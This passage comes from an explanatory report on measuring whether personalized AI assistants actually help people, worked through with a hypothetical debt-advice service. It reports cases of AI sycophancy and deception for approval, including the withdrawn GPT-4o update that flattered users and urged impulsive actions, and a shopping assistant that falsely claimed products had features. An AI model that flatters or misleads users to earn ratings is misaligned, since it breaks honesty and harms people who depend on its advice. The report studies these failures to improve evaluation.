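Hostility to the other side appeared in about 11.6% of the engagement-ranked tweets and 8.5% of the newest ones. Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall (0.53 against 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones (0.52 against 0.47). An A/B test that counted time on the site would not have shown this difference between political tweets and tweets overall.

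The audit compared two lists at one moment, so it can't show lasting effects on attitudes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Stated preferences can mislead too

One remedy is to count what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely fixed this, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

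Kim and colleagues' study of young adults had more hopeful results. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage more with such posts. The study had excluded people who showed no such gap, which partly guaranteed this result. When the participants later built a feed for an imaginary person, it was about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement.

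The two studies may disagree about political balance because they asked different questions. Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's chose for someone else, and people may recommend balanced news that they would not read. Kim and colleagues used imaginary people to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but they acknowledge that participants might have chosen differently for themselves.

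Stated preferences can therefore be aspirational or partisan, and they also depend on what people can recognize. Two of Kim's participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring the attention-grabbing posts that an engagement algorithm would choose. Similarly, a debt client may sincerely want frank, accurate advice and still rate highly an answer that only sounds frank. Asking clients what they want is useful as a second measure in a live test, particularly when the two measures give different results, but it can't replace checking whether the advice worked.

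### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the model more sycophantic still.

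Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The ratings were therefore used in both training and testing. The other two measures were less directly circular, but a user who enjoys flattery may well choose the flattering answer and use the model more.

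The main warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company chose to rely on the good numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

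OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the model's sycophancy clear, and on Monday the company began a full rollback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs data contributed. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Such an effect would matter for personalized assistants, which usually depend on memory of the user.

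OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to try some models with volunteers first, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. The last promise may be the hardest to keep, because someone has to overrule good results based on a judgement that is hard to quantify.

### Approval in everyday use

The GPT-4o problem was obvious enough to come to light within days. Approval can also be misleading in conversations that nobody complains about. As noted earlier, Sharma and colleagues studied over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to those with the potential to disempower them.

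The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief had an above-average approval rate. The rate was much lower when users had acted against their own values or made moral judgements that were not really theirs. This difference makes sense because people who have come to believe something false do not know it. The low ratings for the other kinds of harm offer limited reassurance, since the researchers often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret. Someone who regretted the advice but never returned to the conversation would not be counted.

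In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, only 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. If the number of such conversations doubled, an average approval rate would hardly change. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

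These ratings are limited evidence because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less disempowering answer to the same question. Training on human preferences also may not always make answers more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the model.

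### Waiting longer

Short tests are often good enough for the outcomes companies care about. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted largely agreed that a change seldom has opposite effects in the short and long run. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision made at two weeks would have matched the one made at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, which is also the difference between frank advice and flattery.

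| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time up after 3 months |

Even when the direction of an effect stays the same, its measured size can depend on how long the test runs. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half of its final size. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures only about 28% of the final effect (1 − 2^(−14/30)), while a three-month test captures about 88%.

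One way to see slow effects is to keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for months or years. Facebook's testing system keeps such a group away from all the changes it is testing so that the company can measure their combined effect (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the music service Pandora used fixed groups to study a single question, giving almost 35 million listeners one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

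Google had a harder question: whether people were learning to ignore its advertisements. A long A/B test alone could not answer it, because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements changes with the season and with other updates, and those changes can swamp the slower effect of learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by changing the design:

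1. Show one random group more advertisements than the other, usually for about three months.
2. Then give both groups exactly the same advertisements.
3. Compare how often they click. Since both groups now see the same thing, any difference comes from what they learned earlier.

This method gives results only at the end. To track learning as it happened, the researchers added another group that also saw the extra advertisements, but they picked new members for it each day from people who normally saw the usual number. Both groups saw the same advertisements each day, but only the original group had been seeing the extra ones for a long time.

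Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people learned from the advertisements they saw, becoming more or less willing to click depending on the quality of those advertisements. Google later cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half.

The debt-advice service could use the same design to find out whether its assistant changes clients' standards. Clients would use either a reassuring or a frank assistant for three months, and then both groups would rate the same set of answers. If clients of the reassuring assistant rated frank answers lower than the other group did, the assistant would have taught them to prefer reassurance. An ordinary comparison of ratings could not separate this effect from differences in the quality of the answers. The service should then give everyone whichever assistant has produced better results.

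Surveys can also ask for clients' judgements later. The service might ask a random sample of clients, a month after their last conversation, whether the advice had helped. By then, some would have heard from their lenders. The sample should include clients who stopped using the assistant. The developers should not train on the answers, or the survey will no longer be an independent test.

None of these methods improves a poor outcome measure. Most of the long-run results above concern how much people used a product, but clients may use a debt assistant for years while their debts keep getting worse.

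### Predicting the outcome early

Waiting is expensive, so economists have looked for ways to predict a late outcome from early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. The method needs older records that include both the early measurements and the final outcome:

1. Use the older records to learn how the final outcome Y depends on the early measurements S and a person's characteristics X. This gives the surrogate index, h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], which is the average outcome for people with those measurements and characteristics.
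2. Run a short experiment and calculate the index for everyone in it.
3. Compare the average index between the two versions. The difference is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters alone, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results.

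The method works only if the early measurements capture everything about the version that matters for the outcome. If W is the version a person received, the condition is

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Once the evaluator knows a person's early measurements and characteristics, knowing which version that person used must not help predict the outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls this assumption surrogacy. It names a second assumption, comparability, which means that the relationship between early measurements and outcomes must be the same in the older records as in the new experiment.

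Flattery breaks the first condition. Suppose the debt-advice service uses satisfaction after one week to predict whether a client will have a repayment plan in force after 90 days. In its older records, 50% of satisfied clients had a plan, compared with 30% of the rest. A more flattering assistant then raises the share of satisfied clients from 60% to 80% without changing what anyone does about their debts.

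| | Current assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied clients | 60% | 80% |
| Plans predicted by the index | 42% | 46% |
| Actual plans, all clients | 42% | 42% |
| Actual plans, satisfied clients | 50% | 45% |

The index predicts a gain of 4 points (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%), but there is none. The extra satisfied clients still have only a 30% chance of a plan, so they pull the rate among satisfied clients down to (60 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.3)/80 = 45%. That is how the condition fails:

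P(plan | satisfied, flattering) = 45% ≠ P(plan | satisfied, current) = 50%

Satisfaction was a useful predictor in the older records because clients were often satisfied for a good reason, such as having understood what to do next. The flattering assistant satisfies clients without giving them such a reason. If it also persuaded some clients to put off calling their lenders, the actual rate would fall while the predicted rate still rose. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

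The service should count early steps that lead to a plan and are hard to produce just by pleasing people, such as contacting the lender within two weeks or making a first payment. More data or a more sophisticated model of satisfaction would not help. Early steps can fail as measures too, because an assistant might rush clients into payments they can't keep up, which would raise the early measure and lower the final one.

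Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that an early reading of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a predictor. For the debt-advice service, that would be the share of clients with a plan in force after 30 days. Participants generally preferred simple predictors to elaborate ones. They also preferred predictors learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records, where people who use a product heavily now may do so later just because they have more free time. But few companies have run enough long experiments to learn from. Participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for checking a predictor.

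Netflix has made one of the larger checks. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day results 95% of the time across its 200 tests, but that the precision of the resulting launch decisions was 79%. So about a fifth of the changes favoured by the early predictions would not have been launched based on the later results. Overall agreement can be higher than precision if many of the tested changes would not be launched on either set of results.

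### Setting up the live test

The debt-advice service should decide how to count before it assigns any clients. Its main measure, plans still in force after 90 days, comes from lenders' records. The service should not use this measure in training or for routine choices between versions. If it does use it for those choices, it will need a new group of clients for the final test. Ratings and time spent can still help detect faults, since a sudden fall usually means something has broken.

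The service could keep a random tenth of its clients on the current assistant for a year. Personalization makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the new assistant keeps learning about its clients and may be quite different by the end. The result therefore applies to the whole process of learning and updating rather than to any one version. The service should decide in advance to end the test early if either group is clearly being harmed.

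Results by subgroup matter because an average can hide opposite effects, as it did for political tweets. *PROXIMA* offers a way to find groups of users for whom an early measure is unreliable. The service might report separately on clients close to losing their homes, clients with severe arrears, and clients whose ratings trained the assistant. It should name these groups before the test and keep them few, because if it checks twenty subgroups with no real difference, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With 100 clients on each version and a plan rate of about 42%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

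Deciding how to count clients who leave takes the most care, because the assistant may be the reason they left. For example, the service might test a version so blunt that many clients stop using it.

| | Current assistant | Blunt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clients assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clients who kept using it | 900 | 700 |
| Plans among those who kept using it | 410 (46%) | 350 (50%) |
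| Plans among those who left | 10 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Plans among everyone assigned | 420 (42%) | 380 (38%) |

The blunt assistant looks 4 points better among clients who stayed but is 4 points worse among all clients assigned to it. Only the second comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment, so the service should count every client in their originally assigned group, including those who never opened the assistant.

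Lenders' records make this possible because they cover clients who no longer answer messages. Some clients will still be untraceable. If 50 are missing from each group, the true difference could be up to 50 plans larger or smaller than the service observes, which is enough to erase the 40-plan gap in this example.

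## Measuring what happens after the advice is used

An evaluator can measure some outcomes straight away instead of waiting 90 days. When an answer is meant to help someone do a sum, find a fact or learn a word, the evaluator can set them a task and see whether they manage it.

### Outcomes within minutes

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama to find out whether people can tell which instructions will help them. Its 126 users worked on 300 questions, which were either word problems in arithmetic or trivia questions that take several facts to answer. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question, without giving away the answer. Each round went like this:

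1. The user read both plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer faster and more accurately, or called it a tie.
2. The website gave the user one of the two plans at random, whatever the user had chosen.
3. The user followed the plan one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer.

The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one.

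Nobody could try both plans for a question, because anyone who had finished the first would know the answer. A plan might therefore look good only because better problem-solvers happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. Its central equation is

P(correct on the first try) = σ(γ(θ − β))

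where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when tackled with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time users took over correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β is the more helpful.

Suppose γ = 1. Users with a skill of 1 get plan A, which has a difficulty of 0, and users with a skill of 0 get plan B, which has a difficulty of −0.5. Plan A's users succeed 73% of the time and plan B's 62%, so A has the higher raw average even though B is easier to use. The equation can correct this if the users also answer enough other questions to reveal their skill.

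The table shows how often various guides picked the more helpful plan of the two. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Guide | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |

With about 150 questions in each subject, the margin of error is around 8 points, so neither figure for users' preferences is clearly better than guessing. But the percentages probably make every guide look worse than it is, because each plan had only about seven users and chance often decided which one came out as more helpful. If each plan had seven users, and one really led 80% of users to the right answer and the other 70%, the better plan would have the higher accuracy only about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Going by accuracy alone, even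 a guide that always picked the better plan would therefore score only about 66%.

Users were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected. This result matters most for personalization because a model fit to each person's choices would help if those choices were right for that person, even if they were wrong for most people. The comparison doesn't rely on scores for individual plans. It is fair because the website assigned the plans at random, and it pools thousands of attempts, although it could still have missed an advantage of 3 or 4 points. A personalized model that always gave these users the plan they preferred would have matched their preference labels perfectly but hardly improved their results.

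Users seem to have judged the plans partly by surface features. Five simple features, such as the number of steps and the overlap with the question's wording, explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but only about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped with trivia and none for maths. Familiarity may have misled people too. One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked for her average number of three-pointers. Most users preferred the plan that worked with totals for all 15 games, but only 30% of those who followed it succeeded, compared with 100% of those who worked game by game.

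Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. The usual cause was that the user, or the GPT-4o agent, had carried out a correct step badly, so checking the plans for errors would not have solved the problem.

Students in a flashcard app were no better at judging what helped them. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave 45 students memory aids for difficult English words. One aid links "benevolent" to "benefit", since a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Over three months the app recorded 2,684 preferences of three kinds: ratings of single aids, choices between two aids, and which of the two let students learn the word in fewer attempts.

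Ratings agreed with learning on 50.7% of the 73 pairs that had a clear winner on both measures, and choices agreed with learning on 40.7% of 59 such pairs. With so few pairs, even the lower figure is compatible with chance. The rating a student gave an aid had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the number of attempts that student needed. The study measured only short-term learning, and a test of longer-term memory could have favoured different aids.

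The researchers then trained their model on all three kinds of preference combined. An independent test of that model would need to measure a different outcome, such as recall a month later.

The hypothetical debt-advice service could run a quick test of the same kind. It would show clients two answers about which debts are urgent, ask which they prefer, and give them one at random to keep. The clients would then decide which of five bills to pay first, and the service's advisers would score their decisions. This would test whether clients understood the advice, though some might understand it and still not act on it at home.

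### Hindsight from a simulation

Most debt advice takes much longer than a few minutes to show results. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping experiment showed that ratings can fall in hindsight, tried to avoid the wait by having a language model simulate what happens next.

They start from the difference between the benefit a person predicts and the benefit the person can really expect to experience. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether the lender is about to go to court, and let z be the person's state of mind after talking to the assistant. U(s, z) is the total benefit the person will get, given how someone in that state of mind will act. Then

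foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the person's own beliefs about s

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over a world model's predictions of s

A world model here is a model that predicts what will happen. The assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. Optimism alone can't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model has no access to the conversation, because the person's state of mind then affects that value only through what the person does.

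Suppose doing nothing is worth 10 points to a debt client if the lender is willing to wait, and −20 if the lender is about to go to court. The real chance that the lender will wait is 50%, so doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. A reassuring assistant convinces the client that the chance is 90%, and the client now values doing nothing at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the client rates the assistant at that point, the rating rewards it for giving the client false confidence.

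To train a shopping assistant, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B play a customer who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The simulated customer talked to two shops' chatbots, made a decision, and said which shop had given better service. In the standard version, the customer gave this verdict right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned whether the chosen product had the feature. Each version used 10,000 verdicts for training.

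The researchers scored the real benefit of a decision as −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for assistants based on the small model Llama-2-7B. The simulated customer supplied the satisfaction scores.

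| Verdicts used for training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With hindsight from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| With hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate verdicts achieved nearly perfect satisfaction by telling customers that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then tested two assistants based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Immediate ratings hardly differed, but people who used the hindsight-trained assistant got an average real benefit of 0.43, compared with −0.16 for those who used the other one. Their regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was also lower, at 23% compared with 64%. However, the products and requirements were made up, so participants only read about the outcome and didn't experience it.

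Simulated hindsight removes the assistant's incentive to distort expectations, but it brings in the assumptions of the model that simulates the outcome. In these experiments, the same Llama model served as customer, world model and judge. That probably did little harm in the shop, where a product either had a feature or didn't. Outcomes are less clear-cut in debt advice. If the world model wrongly predicts that most lenders forgive a few missed payments, the simulated client will be glad of reassuring advice even in hindsight, and training will reward that advice. A test that uses the same world model will repeat the mistake.

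Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people in each of 10 shopping scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but 10 matches out of 10 are compatible with a true match rate of about 70%, and all 10 scenarios came from the training set.

Hindsight is also limited to what the simulation reveals. The simulated customers learned whether their purchase was suitable but nothing about the products they didn't buy. One assistant trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had the adjustable racks the customer wanted, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the $950 one and would have been satisfied in hindsight. Similarly, a debt client who hears that the lender accepted a repayment plan may never find out that the lender would have accepted smaller payments.

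Simulated hindsight therefore seems more useful for training an assistant than for evaluating one. An evaluation needs real outcomes, which usually means following people for longer than one session.

### Days and weeks with a personalized assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control received nothing about the person. The analysis covers 992 people.

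Participants noticed the personalization. For how well the assistant knew and adapted to them, they rated the version with memory 0.67 standard deviations above the control and the version with a profile 0.79 above. But they did not find either version more useful or competent than the control. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days by about the same amount in all three groups. Without the control group, the researchers could easily have attributed that rise to personalization.

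After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to take the advice. The version with memory had no stored information about its users yet, so personal information can't have caused the difference in that group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalize, which only the personalized versions had, may have caused it. A control version with the same instructions and a similar stranger's profile would have better isolated the effect of using the person's own information.

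The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They tested only information placed in a prompt, and a model trained on each person's ratings might do better. They recorded what people thought of the advice, so the results don't show whether their relationships improved.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then questioned them again two to three weeks later about what they had done. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. For these people, the researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4o had access to their personal details and questionnaire answers. A control group talked about hobbies.

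Among people who discussed a problem, 77.7% of those with the personalized version said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those without it. The personalized group's well-being at follow-up was also slightly better, by 0.05 on a combined score (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). But people in the hobby group were doing just as well. Without that group, an evaluator would have reported that personalization works. Luettgau and colleagues think that personal information more likely offset a negative effect of talking about one's problems than made anyone better off.

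The trial also shows why following advice is a poor measure of success. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the stakes made little difference to how likely people were to follow it. If clients follow bad advice as readily as good advice, a debt service that measures success by how many did what the assistant suggested will count bad advice as a success too.

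People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. Randomly assigning people to an assistant doesn't rule this out, because they still chose whether to follow its advice.

### Trials of flattering and friendly assistants

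People reward flattery even in blind comparisons. Several trials have varied flattery or friendliness on purpose to see what it does to users.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Those whose assistant endorsed their actions rated its answers about 9% higher. They also felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

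The researchers asked these questions right after the conversation, so they measured intentions rather than actual apologies. They also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The other experiment avoided that problem by using written dilemmas in which online readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong. Its effects on both measures were larger, but its participants were only imagining themselves in the situation.

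Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), even though they spent about as much time with others.

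In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they most wanted to continue using. A developer who relied on that blind test would have launched the assistant whose users ended up less satisfied with their social lives. But the difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They found no significant difference in how well participants felt other people understood them, or in intellectual humility.

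People's own ratings can also change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it behave either more like a friend or less like one. They had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

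People became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Most preference datasets contain only first reactions, so a model trained on them could become friendlier than its users will want a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the assistant had access to the person's earlier conversations. This kind of personalization had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant, which fits the results of *Tailored to you*.

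Long use can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT and reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. If an evaluator asked people at the end of such a trial which adviser they preferred, their answers would partly reflect the trial's effect on their preferences.

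### A trial that found benefits

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report better results for Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list. At the end, students with the app rated their positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than students on the waiting list did. They also had slightly better trends in loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and general flourishing. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

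Flourish adapts to each user's mood, goals and behaviour, but the trial can't show that this adaptation helped. Students with the app had a chatbot, exercises, rewards, weekly reports and instructions to use it at least twice a week, while students on the waiting list had none of these. To isolate the effect of personalization, the trial would have needed another group using the same app with a chatbot and activities that didn't adapt to the user. The hobby group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

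The benefits are also uncertain. Cachia and colleagues list eleven measures of well-being, including subscales, and none of the differences in trend would pass a strict correction for that many tests. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. But the analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, which many studies of apps don't do.

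### What a 90-day trial costs

The debt-advice service needs many more clients to measure repayment plans than to collect ratings. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, it needs about

clients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose 40% of clients would have a plan in force after 90 days with the current assistant, and the service wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. It then needs

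7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 clients per group

or 3,060 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are very expensive to detect.

| Percentages to tell apart | Clients per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 |
| 43% and 45% | 9,670 |

The last row may be the most realistic one for personalization. In PRISM-X, the pooled model achieved most of the personalized model's gain over the generic one. If a pooled assistant raised the share of clients with a plan from 40% to 43%, and personalization added another 2 points, the service would need over 19,000 clients to confirm that personalization helped. A small service can't run a test that large. It could still find out whether the personalized assistant beats the current one, but it wouldn't know how much of the gain came from personalization.

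The 200 clients who rated answers are far too few for either purpose. With two groups of 100, a study could reliably detect a rise from 40% only if it reached about 60%.

Clients in the trial also have to supply whatever the assistant needs to personalize its advice, such as ten ratings each. The service should collect these from both groups, because comparing answers about debt may teach people something. If only the personalized group gave ratings, the measured effect of personalization would include anything they learned from rating.

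Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If 300 clients a month agree to take part, enrolling 3,060 will take more than ten months, and the last results will arrive three months later. The service can shorten the trial by adjusting the results for what it knows about clients when they enroll. If their income and arrears explain 20% of the variation in who has a plan after 90 days, the number needed falls by about a fifth, to around 1,220 per group.

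The service could also start with a quick test to discard versions whose advice clients misunderstand, and save the 90-day trial for the comparison it most needs to make. Planorama, for example, cost about $4,000, or less than a dollar for each attempt to follow a plan.

### Weaknesses of outcome studies

Measuring outcomes removes the circularity of testing on ratings, but outcome studies can mislead in other ways. In *Tailored to you*, the researchers analysed only people who completed all five sessions, which excluded about 10% of those who started. Dropout was similar in all three groups, which is reassuring, but the groups could still have lost different kinds of people. Participants also earned $20 an hour and a bonus for finishing, so a debt-advice service should expect to lose a larger share of its clients.

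If the debt-advice service expects to trace only 90% of its clients through lenders' records, it should enrol 1,700 per group to end up with 1,530. Enrolling more clients keeps the sample large enough but doesn't remove any bias. If the untraceable clients are mostly people who moved to escape their creditors, the results will still describe only the clients who could be traced.

Self-reports are another weak point. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports that they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or tried to please the researchers. Self-reports can also differ from records. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, transcripts suggest that the rate of personal disclosure grew faster among people whose assistant had a memory than in the control group, but participants' own reports of how intimate the conversations were showed no such difference.

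Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. Balepur and colleagues defined a helpful plan as one that leads to a fast and correct answer, but a user who wanted to learn how to solve such problems might reasonably have preferred the slower plan. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as good, which it usually is, but some relationships are better ended. The debt-advice service partly addressed this problem by letting a panel of clients choose its main outcome, but it should still publish every outcome it measured.

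Most follow-ups are short. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) tested AI-generated behaviour-change programmes on 300 people but measured every outcome at the end of the session, before participants had much chance to change. Even the Flourish trial lasted only six weeks, which is too short to measure outcomes such as repaying a debt, which can take years.

Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a short follow-up can miss. Suppose each month's benefit counts δ times as much as the month before, with δ below 1. If the follow-up runs to month N, the difference between two assistants that it misses is at most

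δ^(N+1) × (best monthly benefit − worst monthly benefit) / (1 − δ)

The largest possible difference over all time is the same expression without δ^(N+1), so a follow-up to month N could miss up to a share δ^(N+1) of it. With δ = 0.9, that is 0.9⁴, or 66%, for a follow-up to month 3, and 25% for a follow-up to month 12. These are worst cases for a client who discounts the future steeply. A short follow-up could miss even more with a more patient client.

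The service could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by checking the lenders' records for the same clients again after a year. Some plans that were in force on day 90 will have failed by then, and some clients who had no plan may have paid off their debts.
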